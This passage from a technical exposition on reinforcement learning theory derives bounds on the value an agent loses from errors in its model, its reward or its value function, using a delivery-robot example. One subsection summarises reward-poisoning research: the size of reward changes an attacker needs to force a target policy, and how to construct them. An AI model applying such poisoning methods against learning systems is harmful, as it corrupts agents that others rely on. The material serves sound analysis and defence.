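The transition part is γε_T/(1−γ) as a share of the largest possible value. This share grows with the effective horizon, while the reward part's share does not, so a model that is accurate enough for a short task may be too inaccurate for a long one.

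### Counting overlap instead of distance

For γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, the lemma bounds the gap between a policy's values in the two models by 49.5 when ε_T = 0.01 and by 495 when ε_T = 0.1. The second bound is uninformative because every policy's value lies between 0 and 100.

Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the recursion, which counts a further ε_T/2 of the total probability as misplaced at every step, even though probability that is already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. With ε_T = 0.1, this adds up to all of the probability after 20 steps and five times that after 100.

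They therefore track the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals one minus half the sum of absolute differences. The policy starts in the same state in reality and in the model, so the overlap is initially 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With ε_T = 0.1, this lower bound is about 36 per cent after 20 steps and 0.6 per cent after 100.

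One can picture two robots that start together, one in the real world and one in the model, and separate at each step with probability at most ε_T/2. While they are together, their rewards differ by at most ε_R. After they separate, the worst case is that one earns 1 at every step and the other earns nothing. With qₜ = (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ for the chance that they are still together, the gap in value is at most the sum over t of γᵗ × (qₜε_R + 1 − qₜ), which comes to

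|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

This bound can never exceed the largest possible value. The table compares it with the standard one when the rewards are exact.

| γ | ε_T | Largest possible value | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

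With exact rewards, the standard bound is too large by a factor of 1 + γε_T/(2(1−γ)), which is close to 1 as long as ε_T is much smaller than 1−γ. Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is the linear approximation to theirs for small errors, so it is close to theirs for very accurate models and short horizons. The pattern is similar for a fixed number of steps without discounting. Over 100 steps with ε_T = 0.01, the standard bound is 24.75 and Lobel and Parr's is about 21.2.

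The new bound is also the best possible, because a two-state example attains it. The states are the robot's delivery round and its ditch. In reality, the round always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 per step, so its value is 1/(1−γ). In the model, the round gives a reward of 1 − ε_R per step, and at each step the robot falls into the ditch with probability ε_T/2 and stays there with no further reward. The round's modelled value is therefore (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)), and the difference between the two values equals the bound.

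In this example the transition error works like a lower discount factor, as Lobel and Parr point out. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the robot's model discounts the round by 0.985 per step, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 67. With ε_T = 0.1 the horizon shrinks to about 17.

If ε_T is zero, the bound reduces to ε_R/(1−γ), the limit from the last section, which cannot be improved. When both errors are present, the bound is less than the sum of the bounds for each error alone. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.1 alone gives a bound of 10. If ε_T is also 0.1, the reward error raises the bound only from 83.2 to 84.9, because it matters only until the two paths separate.

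### What a planner can lose

Doubling the tight bound gives an upper bound on the value lost by planning in the wrong model. At γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the loss is at most 66.2 out of a possible 100. At ε_T = 0.1 the doubled bound is 166, which is above the maximum loss and so again uninformative. It rules out a total loss only while ε_T is below 2(1−γ)/γ, or about 0.02 here. The doubled standard bound stops doing so at about 0.01, so the tight bound only doubles the transition error that a planner can tolerate before the guarantee becomes uninformative.

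Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the loss directly. They assume exact rewards between 0 and some maximum and a model that misplaces at most a share k of the probability. If the maximum is 1, the loss in a discounted infinite-horizon task is at most 2γk/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−k))). With k = ε_T/2, this is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound for ε_R = 0, although the proofs differ.

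Mastin and Jaillet work backwards from the end of the task and ask how an adversary could make a worthless state look as valuable as possible. The adversary can shift a share k of the probability to the best next state, which raises the estimate by k times the largest possible value. Only the remaining 1−k can then carry over errors from later steps. For a discounted task, the recursion becomes

D ≤ γk/(1−γ) + γ(1−k)D.

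The usual proof has γD in place of γ(1−k)D. When the rewards are exact, the missing factor of 1−k accounts for the whole difference between the standard bound and the tight one.

Their worst case shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. In an undiscounted task, the agent makes a single choice at the start, between paths A and B. Path A gives steady rewards and, at each step, a chance k of reaching a jackpot, a state that gives the maximum reward for the rest of the task. Path B gives no reward. The model's only error is that it assigns the chance of a jackpot to B instead of A.

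The steady rewards are set so that both paths look equally good in the model, each worth half of A's true value. A tiny immediate bonus for B then makes the agent choose B, and it gives up all the reward it would have received from A. Half of the loss comes from underestimating A and half from overestimating B, as in the one-state example for reward errors. The construction works for tasks of at most (1−k)/k steps, which is 19 for k = 0.05.

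Mastin and Jaillet think such cases are unlikely in practice. They suggest treating the transition probabilities as random variables with known distributions instead of assuming an adversary chooses them.

### Accuracy at a single value function

The worst case requires the model to shift probability from the best states to the worst, and many modelling errors don't do this. Suppose the delivery round could begin in either of two streets that are equally good in every respect. If the road always leads to one and the model always predicts the other, ε_T is 2, its maximum, but the robot loses nothing because the mistake doesn't affect any value.

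Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, highlight an older result that takes this into account and trace it to Whitt (1978). Let Ṽ be the model's optimal value function, which gives the best value obtainable in the model from each state. Let m be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the average of Ṽ over the true next states and its average over the modelled ones. If the rewards are exact, the policy that is optimal in the model loses at most 2γm/(1−γ).

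So the model can predict the wrong next state as long as it gets that state's value right, measured by the model's own value function, Ṽ. Using Ṽ is enough because, if m is zero, Ṽ also satisfies the equation that defines optimal values in the real process. That equation has only one solution, so Ṽ is the true optimal value function and the plan is optimal.

The standard bound on the loss is the special case where we know nothing about Ṽ. Misplacing a share ε_T/2 of the probability changes the average of Ṽ by at most ε_T/2 times the span of Ṽ. This span can be as large as 1/(1−γ), and substituting that value gives γε_T/(1−γ)² again. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up errors over time, as with rewards, and the other comes from the difference in value between the best and worst states.

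That second factor depends on the task. If the robot could get from any state to any other within five steps on average, no two states would differ in optimal value by more than 5. If the model has a span of 5, with γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the loss is at most about 5 out of 100, whereas the standard bound is 99. Transition errors can therefore lose the most value where mistakes are irreversible, as in the ditch.

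Bozkurt and colleagues extend the idea to models that are also wrong about rewards. They take one value function, compute the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state under both the real process and the model, and take the largest difference. With the model's own optimal value function, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times this difference. With the real process's optimal value function, the factor is 2/(1−γ)², which is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99.

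The mismatch combines reward and transition errors, so they can cancel. Suppose the robot's model has a 0.1 chance of the ditch instead of 0.2, and a battery saving of 0.1 instead of 1. The shortcut is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 in the model, which is its true value, and the robot correctly takes the road. The mismatch is zero, so the bound based on it is also zero. The simulation lemma adds the two errors and gives a bound of 36, although no policy can earn more than 10 in this task.

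An engineer who has a slow but accurate simulator and a fast approximate one can also compute the mismatch with little computation. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that this requires only one round of updates in the accurate model, while finding the exact loss would require solving that model. An engineer who has only data from the real process must estimate the mismatch, and the bound still depends on the worst state and action.

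### Average errors and small displacements

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári object to this dependence on the worst case because most learning algorithms reduce some kind of average error, and the largest error may fall only slowly when the data are unevenly spread over many states. They study models that compress the state space, for example by grouping similar states, and that compute values only in the compressed space.

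For these models, they prove a bound on the loss averaged over a chosen distribution of states. One term of the bound depends on the model's average error under the same distribution and is not multiplied by the effective horizon. Another term, which is multiplied by the effective horizon, still contains the largest error over the compressed states. They expect this error to be easier to control than the largest error over all the original states, so the gain depends on how well the compression works.

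ε_T also does not account for how far apart two states are, a weakness that Bozkurt and colleagues remedy. Suppose a robot's wheels slip a little at random, and its model leaves out the slipping. The model predicts one exact position, while the real positions spread continuously around it. The two distributions do not overlap, so ε_T is 2 and the simulation lemma guarantees nothing, even if the slip is a fraction of a millimetre.

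Another bound replaces ε_T with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For a model that ignores random noise with an average of zero, this distance is at most the average size of the noise. The loss is then at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average noise size times the steepest slope of the model's value function. If the slip averages one centimetre and the value changes by at most 1 per metre, the loss at γ = 0.99 is at most about 2 out of 100. The result supports the engineers' rule of thumb that one may ignore small noise when planning, but only where value changes gradually. The rule can fail at the edge of a ditch, where a slip of one centimetre can lose all the value.

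Ávila Pires and Szepesvári warn that it is not enough for a model to get the optimal values right, and they criticise several papers for bounding the difference between the optimal values of the model and those of the real process. Suppose that one of two roads leads to the round and the other into the ditch, and the model swaps them. The model's optimal values are still exactly right in every state, since the depot is worth 9, the round 10 and the ditch nothing in both the model and the real process. But the robot drives into the ditch, because it uses the model's transitions to choose a road. Accurate values do protect an agent that uses the true transitions to choose its actions.

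## Errors in the value function: acting greedily on an approximation

An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly can still act badly if it cannot compute the optimal value function V* from them. The delivery robot has only three states, so its V* is a list of three numbers: 9 for the depot, 10 for the round and 0 for the ditch. Most tasks of interest have far more states, and Van Roy points out in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* that computing and storing a separate value for each one is typically infeasible. Practical methods therefore fit a function with fewer parameters, which only approximates V*.

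The agent then follows the greedy policy for this approximation. In each state, it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted approximate value of the next state. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal, and the agent could choose the best action in each state without comparing whole policies. In 1994, Singh and Yee asked how much performance is lost when the approximation is slightly wrong, and in particular whether small errors could lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

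### Singh and Yee's theorem

Let v be an approximate value function that differs from V* by at most ε in every state. The optimal action value is Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)], where s′ is the next state. The agent instead computes q(s, a), the same expression with v in place of V*. Since only the discounted second term is wrong, q differs from Q* by at most γε.

Now let z be the state with the largest value loss, and call that loss L. Let a be an optimal action in z and b the greedy one. This is a single choice with a proxy that is accurate to within γε, so the argument from the first section applies:

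Q*(z, b) ≥ q(z, b) − γε ≥ q(z, a) − γε ≥ Q*(z, a) − 2γε.

Taking b for one step and acting optimally afterwards therefore costs at most 2γε. But the agent continues with the greedy policy, which loses at most L from the next state. Discounting that loss by one step gives L ≤ 2γε + γL, and so

**L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)**.

Singh and Yee interpret this as a loss of about twice the approximation error at each step. They attribute the theorem to Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 book on dynamic programming and wanted to bring it to machine learning researchers' attention. Their bound is smaller than his by a factor of γ, because errors in v affect the agent's choice only through the next state.

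The proof needs little change when other things are inexact as well.

| What is inexact | Loss per step at most | Total loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| State values, by ε | 2γε | 2γε/(1−γ) |
| State values, by ε, and rewards, by α | 2γε + 2α | (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ) |
| Action values, by ε | 2ε | 2ε/(1−γ) |
| State values, by ε, and the agent picks an action within η of the best | 2γε + η | (2γε + η)/(1−γ) |

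The second row is Singh and Yee's corollary for approximate payoffs, their word for rewards. The third row applies to Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values directly from experience. A Q-learning agent chooses an action by comparing its estimates of these values, without needing the rewards or transition probabilities. The errors in the estimates are not discounted in this comparison, so the factor γ disappears from the numerator.

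The last row comes from the online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* and matters when there are too many actions to check them all. η is a shortfall in a single choice, and the agent can incur it again at every step, unlike the planner's shortfall in the section on reward errors.

*The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis to tasks in which the agent guards against the worst outcome instead of maximising the average.

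### An error of half a per cent that stops the robot

In the earlier example, the robot's goal is 50 steps away, with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 for arriving. The optimal value is 0.6050 where the robot stands and 0.6111 one step closer. The difference is only 0.0061, although the whole walk is worth 0.605.

Suppose v is 0.00306 too high at the starting point and 0.00306 too low one step ahead. Standing still then looks as good as walking. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of standing still, it faces the same choice at the next time step and never leaves. It loses the full 0.605, which equals the bound 2γε/(1−γ), so the bound cannot be tightened in general. With a slightly larger error, standing still would look strictly better than walking.

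An error of about half a per cent of the value at stake causes this total failure. A greedy agent mainly has to identify which neighbouring state is closer to the goal, rather than how much the goal is worth. Over a long horizon, neighbouring states have nearly equal values, so a small error can change which one ranks higher.

As the horizon grows, the allowable error also becomes a smaller fraction of the largest possible value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that value is 1/(1−γ), and the theorem rules out a total loss only if ε is below 1/(2γ), which is roughly 0.5 when γ is near 1. This limit is about 0.5% of the largest value at γ = 0.99 and 0.05% at γ = 0.999. The corresponding limit for reward errors is half the range of the rewards, whatever the discount factor.

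Even when ε is small enough, Singh and Yee's warning about goal-reaching tasks applies, because a small loss of discounted value can mean complete failure. They also stress that their theorem does not establish whether a learning method will find a good approximation, and they mention informal reports from researchers who had difficulty finding one.

### The Bellman residual: an error that engineers can compute

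A practical drawback of the theorem is that computing ε requires knowing V*, which would make an approximation unnecessary. Singh and Yee credit Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird with pointing this out.

One can, however, check whether v is self-consistent. Tv(s) denotes the highest value of R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] over all actions a, which is the value state s should have if v gave the correct values for the next states. The optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation, TV* = V*. For any other function, the difference Tv(s) − v(s) is the Bellman residual in state s, and δ denotes its largest absolute value over all states.

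If two value functions differ by at most ε, their updated versions differ by at most γε, because the update discounts the next state. Going from V* to v by way of Tv therefore gives ε ≤ γε + δ, and so

ε ≤ δ/(1−γ).

Singh and Yee take this bound from Porteus's *Some Bounds for Discounted Sequential Decision Processes* (1971). Porteus mentions that bounds on the optimal values can also help to identify actions that are not optimal. A planner can discard an action if the highest value it could have is below the lowest value another action could have.

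For the delivery robot, suppose that v is wrong by 0.5 in every state:

| State | V* | v | Tv | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot | 9 | 8.5 | 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 | +0.05 |
| round | 10 | 9.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.55 | +0.05 |
| ditch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | −0.05 |

An engineer who knows only the last three columns can calculate δ = 0.05 and conclude that v is off by at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is exactly the largest error here. The definition of δ needs the absolute value, which Singh and Yee's note omits. Without it, δ would not bound the error of a function that is too high by the same amount in every state, because all its residuals are negative.

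Substituting δ/(1−γ) for ε in the theorem bounds the loss by 2γδ/(1−γ)². For the robot, this bound is 9 out of a possible 10, although the greedy policy takes the road and loses nothing. Singh and Yee refer readers to Williams and Baird for tighter bounds. *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994) also addresses them. The square in the denominator is unnecessary, as is easiest to see with a learned reward.

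### Two routes from a reward error to a loss

Suppose that R̂ differs from R by at most α and that the agent computes the optimal values for R̂ exactly. The section on reward errors showed directly that the agent's loss is at most 2α/(1−γ). Singh and Yee's corollary gives another way to bound this loss.

A reward error of α changes the value of each policy by at most α/(1−γ), so it also changes the optimal value by at most α/(1−γ). The agent therefore acts greedily on values that are wrong by up to ε = α/(1−γ) and rewards that are wrong by up to α. The corollary bounds its loss by

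(2γα/(1−γ) + 2α)/(1−γ) = 2α/(1−γ)².

| Step, for γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01 | Direct route | Route through the value function |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the optimal values | not needed | at most 1 |
| Limit on the loss | 2 | 200 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. The direct route therefore guarantees a loss of at most two per cent, while the longer route, starting from the same premise about the same agent, guarantees nothing.

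The longer route loses information when it replaces the reward error with a value error, because the corollary uses only the fact that each state's value is wrong by at most α/(1−γ). It must therefore allow for the worst combination of errors at every step, even if no single reward function could produce them all. But the agent's values all come from a single reward function, R̂. If a state's value is too high because R̂ is too high ten steps later, the values of the states on the way there are too high for the same reason.

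The corollary counts the same reward error repeatedly. An error in the reward at step t affects the value of every state the agent occupies from step 0 to step t, so summing the value errors over these steps counts it t + 1 times. The sum of (t + 1)γᵗ over all t is 1/(1−γ)², whereas counting each reward error once gives 1/(1−γ).

The corollary has to cover cases like the robot that stood still, which lost the walk's entire value although its value estimates were wrong by at most 0.00306. A learned reward that is wrong by at most 0.0000306 per step also keeps value errors within 0.00306, but a robot that plans with this reward loses at most 0.0061, or one per cent of the walk's value. The robot that stood still lost more because its approximation overrates one state and underrates the next, a pattern that such a small reward error cannot create.

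The difference is in the Bellman residual. Values computed from R̂ have a residual of at most α under the true reward, about 0.00003 here, because the updates under the two rewards differ only in the immediate reward. For the robot that stands still, the residual at the starting point is about 0.006, two hundred times as large.

This suggests treating a residual as a reward error from the start. If we subtract the residual of any approximation v in each state from the reward of every action there, v satisfies the Bellman equation for the altered reward and is therefore its optimal value function. The subtraction is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not change which of them is greedy. A policy that is greedy for v is therefore optimal for a reward that differs from R by at most δ, and the direct theorem limits its loss to 2δ/(1−γ), where the factor 1−γ is not squared.

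A slightly sharper version uses the span of the residual. The residual at the first step is the same for every policy, since all of them start in the same state, so it cancels from the comparison. What remains is

loss ≤ γ × span/(1−γ).

*Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) uses this as a stopping rule. A planner that tolerates a given loss can stop improving v once the span of v's residual is at most (1−γ)/γ times that loss. For the delivery robot, the residuals of +0.05 and −0.05 have a span of 0.1, so the bound is 0.9 instead of 9. If v were 3 too high in every state, all the residuals would be −0.3 and the bound would correctly be zero.

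### Repeated approximation

In practice, algorithms build v in rounds and can make a new error in each one. Value iteration starts with any function v₀ and sets vₖ₊₁ = Tvₖ in each round. Without errors, each round multiplies the distance to V* by at most γ. Approximate value iteration adds an error of up to ε per round, usually because the algorithm has to fit the updated values with a simpler function.

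The distance to V* then settles at no more than ε/(1−γ), since each round multiplies the old distance by γ and adds ε. Inserting this into Singh and Yee's theorem gives a long-run loss of at most

2γε/(1−γ)².

This bound is standard. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) lists some two dozen works in which its constant appears. At γ = 0.99 the constant is 19,800, so an error of 0.01 per round allows a loss of up to 198.

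Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis proved in a 1996 book that approximate policy iteration has the same limit. This algorithm estimates the value of its current policy to within ε, then switches to the policy that is greedy for the estimate. Each round multiplies the old loss by γ and adds at most 2γε/(1−γ), so the additions, shrunk by γ in each later round, sum to at most 2γε/(1−γ)².

This proof also bounds the loss through a value error, and a more careful argument could remove the square if the error were the same function in every round. Value iteration would then converge to some v with a residual of at most ε, and the previous argument would bound the loss by 2γε/(1−γ). But the errors may differ from round to round, in which case the values need not converge.

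Scherrer and Lesner demonstrate this with a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, taken from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's book. In state 1, the agent stays put and receives zero reward. In every other state, it can move down one state for zero reward or stay and receive a negative reward. Moving is always optimal, so the optimal value is zero in every state. In round k, the approximation error is −ε in state k, +ε in state k + 1, and zero elsewhere.

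The table shows the resulting values for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

| Round | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Where staying now looks as good as moving | Penalty per step there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | state 2 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −1.90 | +1.90 | 0 | state 3 | 3.42 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −2.71 | +2.71 | state 4 | 4.88 |

Errors move up the chain at the same speed as the updates, so each new error adds to the discounted earlier ones. After many rounds, one state's value is underestimated by almost 10 and the value of the state above it is overestimated by as much. An agent in the upper state then rates staying and leaving equally, even though staying carries a penalty of almost 18 per step. If it chooses to stay and follows that policy forever, it loses almost 180, the most the bound allows. The same chain also reaches this limit for policy iteration.

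Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, proved that the intermediate algorithms do no better in the worst case. These algorithms evaluate each policy with a fixed number of updates, so value iteration and policy iteration are the two extremes. After k rounds, the loss in all of them is at most

2(γ−γᵏ)ε/(1−γ)² + 2γᵏD/(1−γ),

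where D is the largest error of the initial values. The second term shrinks with more rounds, while the first approaches the long-run limit.

The worst case requires errors timed exactly to the updates. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes the bounds for policy iteration as often conservative in experiments, where a few rounds usually bring most of the improvement. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) points out that if the policies stop changing, the bound improves by a factor of the effective horizon, to 2γε/(1−γ). The final policy is then greedy for an estimate of its own value, and no new policy adds further errors.

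But according to *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022), Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis considered convergence quite uncommon unless the errors are extremely small. The same paper analyses an algorithm that changes the policy less in each round. This dampens the oscillation between policies, but the algorithm needs more rounds and its long-run bound stays the same.

### Following the policies in turn

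The chain example also suggests a remedy, which is to cycle through recent policies. The greedy policy stays in state 4 after round 3, only in state 3 after round 2, and only in state 2 after round 1. Suppose an agent in state 4 follows the newest policy for one step, the second newest for the next and the oldest for the third, then repeats the cycle. It loses 4.88 on the first step, moves down to state 3 under the second policy and to state 2 under the third, and loses nothing more. An agent that always followed the newest policy would lose 48.8.

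Scherrer and Lesner prove that, in general, an agent that cycles through the last m policies from approximate value iteration has a long-run loss of at most 2γε/((1−γ)(1−γᵐ)). With m = 1 this is the usual bound, and as m grows it approaches 2γε/(1−γ). The following figures are for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

| Policies in the cycle | Long-run loss at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 198 |
| 10 | 20.7 |
| 50 | 5.0 |
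| 100 | 3.1 |
| no limit | 1.98 |

About 1/(1−γ) policies, as many as there are steps in the effective horizon, are enough to bring the bound within 60 per cent of its lowest value, but the agent has to store them all.

Changing policies can help, even though every MDP has an optimal policy that never changes, because of how value iteration computes its estimates. Each vₖ comes from applying the newest greedy policy for one step and then using vₖ₋₁, which came from the previous policy. So vₖ approximates the value of following the policies from newest to oldest, and it can be a much poorer estimate of the value of following the newest one forever.

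Lesner and Scherrer compare this with ending the task after T steps and computing a separate policy for each number of steps left. With errors of ε per round, the loss is then at most 2(1−γᵀ)ε/(1−γ) plus the discounted reward available after step T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, that later reward is worth less than 0.005. This approach also removes the extra factor of the effective horizon from the bound, but it needs ten times as many policies as a cycle of 100.

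Besides changing its final output, policy iteration must evaluate the whole cycle in each round instead of only the newest policy. In one of Scherrer and Lesner's two versions, the cycle grows to include every policy so far. This version has the lowest long-run bound, but its performance can fall from one round to the next even without errors. The other version keeps the cycle at a fixed length. Without errors, each new cycle is at least as good as the previous cycle started from its oldest policy, but not necessarily as good as the previous cycle in its usual order.

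Lesner and Scherrer later showed that the bound for cycles is also tight. For any cycle length, they constructed a task in which a jump further up the chain replaces staying. The other policies bring the agent back by the time the newest policy acts again, and it repeats the same mistake. Cycling therefore reduces the worst-case loss but cannot eliminate it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that count

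Averaging errors over rounds can also limit their build-up. Some algorithms do this with a KL penalty, which grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the previous policy's. The policy then depends on a weighted average of past value estimates, in which independent errors partly cancel.

It is less clear whether they do so in practice, because successive estimates often come from the same neural network and overlapping data. *StaQ* (2025) tests this in simple environments where the exact action values are available for comparison. The averaged error fell below the error of the latest estimate as the rounds progressed. A uniform bound cannot rely on this result, since it must also hold when all the errors are in the same direction.

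The loss also depends on how the algorithm weights the states. Van Roy studies approximations that divide the states into groups and give all the states in a group the same value. After each update, the algorithm replaces the values in a group with their weighted average. Let e be the smallest uniform error of any such function. The greedy policy for the function that value iteration converges to loses at most 4γe/(1−γ)². Van Roy proves that the loss can come arbitrarily close to this bound if all states have equal weight.

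Now suppose each state's weight is the long-run share of time that the resulting policy spends there. The loss, averaged with these weights, is then at most 2γe/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the constant falls from 39,600 to 198. With these weights, the residuals average to zero over the states the policy visits, so overrating one state offsets underrating another.

The choice of weights is circular because the policy and the values depend on each other. TD(0), an algorithm that updates values along the agent's own path, applies such weights automatically. If the agent also explores a little at random, a suitable solution is guaranteed to exist, though the exploration adds a small term to the bound. Van Roy leaves open whether TD(0) always finds that solution.

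The choice of error measure affects what a fitted value function guarantees. Regression usually minimises the mean squared error, but *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that the mean absolute error controls the greedy policy's loss better. Both measures are averages over data, whereas the ε in Singh and Yee's theorem is the maximum error over all states.

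## When the loss is smaller than the bound

The bound 2ε/(1−γ) covers the worst pair of rewards within ε of each other, so the loss in a particular task can be much smaller. The delivery robot with the overrated shortcut lost only 0.8, while the bound was 20. Someone who knows more about the task than just the size of ε can often prove a smaller bound, sometimes zero.

### Action gaps

The gap of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the value an agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Let Δ be the smallest gap of any non-optimal action in any state. If 2ε/(1−γ) is less than Δ, the policy π̂ is exactly optimal:

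1. Suppose π̂ takes a non-optimal action a in some state s.
2. From s, it then earns at most Q*(s, a), so it loses at least Δ.
3. This contradicts the theorem, which limits the loss from every state to 2ε/(1−γ).

In a task with finitely many states and actions, the loss is therefore either zero from every state or at least Δ from some state, so it does not shrink gradually to zero as ε falls. The robot has a choice only at the depot, where the road is worth 9 and the shortcut 8.2, so Δ is 0.8. The robot takes the road under any learned reward that is accurate to within 0.04 everywhere.

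An error above 0.04 need not change the policy. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives limits on the error needed when an attacker alters an agent's rewards to make it adopt a target policy. Let G be the largest gap among the actions that the target policy takes. The paper proves that the attacker must fail if all reward changes have to be smaller than (1−γ)G/2, and can succeed if changes above (1+γ)G/2 are possible. The smallest sufficient change lies between these limits, which differ by a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99.

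The lower limit holds even if the attacker watches the agent's value estimates and adapts each change to them, so it also covers reward errors that vary during training. To reach the upper limit, the attacker raises the value of each target action by G/2, lowers the values of the alternatives by G/2, and computes the rewards that produce these values. Each reward then changes by at most G/2 from the change in its own action's value, plus γG/2 from the change in the next state's value. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) uses the same method for an attacker who edits stored rewards.

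For the robot and its shortcut, the two limits are 0.04 and 0.76, and the exact value is 1/7, or about 0.143. The attacker raises the rewards for the shortcut and the ditch by ε and lowers those for the road and the delivery round by ε. This reduces the road's lead to 0.8 − 5.6ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1/7. The figure 5.6 is the effective horizon of 10 times 0.56, the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' occupancy distributions. Both policies spend most of their time on the delivery round, so an error there affects both.

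The lower limit is exact when a single choice determines all later rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of r at every step from the first, and the other gives zero. The gap between their values is r/(1−γ). The two actions become equal if the error lowers the first action's reward by r/2 per step and raises the second's by the same amount, and r/2 is half of (1−γ) times the gap.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that maximise average reward per step. It shows that an attacker who wants the agent to adopt a target policy only needs to make that policy better than its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. With ten states and four actions, that takes 30 comparisons instead of more than a million.

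Without discounting, their lower limit replaces 1−γ with the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. If two pairs have no next states in common, the overlap and the limit are both zero. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) extends the analysis to discounted tasks and to attackers who can also alter the transitions. Its lower limit falls as the target policy's values span a wider range, because moving probability between states then changes the value more.

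Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large action gaps as a defence, but long tasks tend to have small gaps. For the robot 50 steps from its goal, with γ = 0.99, standing still for one step only delays the reward, so the gap is 0.00605. The test therefore certifies the optimal policy only for errors below 0.00003. The robot actually keeps walking until ε reaches about 0.0043, even if R̂ overrates standing still and underrates everything else. The test is more than a hundred times too strict here because it compares the value lost by wasting one step with reward errors accumulated over the entire horizon.

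With continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, there are usually actions that are worse than the best one by an arbitrarily small amount, so Δ is zero and the test never applies.

### Large errors that change nothing

Some errors in the reward cause no loss, however large they are. Earlier sections showed this for adding a constant and multiplying by a positive factor. Potential-based shaping is a much larger family of harmless changes. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) in *STARC* with showing that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

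The proof is a cancellation. Along any path, the discounted sum of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The value of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

Suppose the robot's learned reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 50 on the delivery round and 0 elsewhere. Each entry in the table is an average over the possible next states.

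| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, road | 0 | 45 | +45 |
| depot, shortcut | 1 | 37 | +36 |
| round, deliver | 1 | −4 | −5 |
| ditch, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot now receives a large bonus for reaching the round and a penalty for every step it spends there. Delivering forever is worth −40, so the road is worth 45 + 0.9 × (−40) = 9 and the shortcut 37 + 0.72 × (−40) = 8.2. Both values are the same as under the true reward, so the loss is zero. However, the uniform error is 45, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 900. Using the span of the error lowers the bound only to 500.

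A constant error c is the special case of shaping in which the potential is −c/(1−γ) in every state. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem that, in a given environment, the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies are shaping, positive rescaling and, when rewards depend on the next state, redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing its average.

The earlier bound for rescaled rewards also holds with shaping. If R̂ is within ε of a shaped version of αR, with α positive, then π̂ loses at most 2ε/(α(1−γ)) under R, because shaping does not change any policy's loss.

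### Distances that ignore harmless differences

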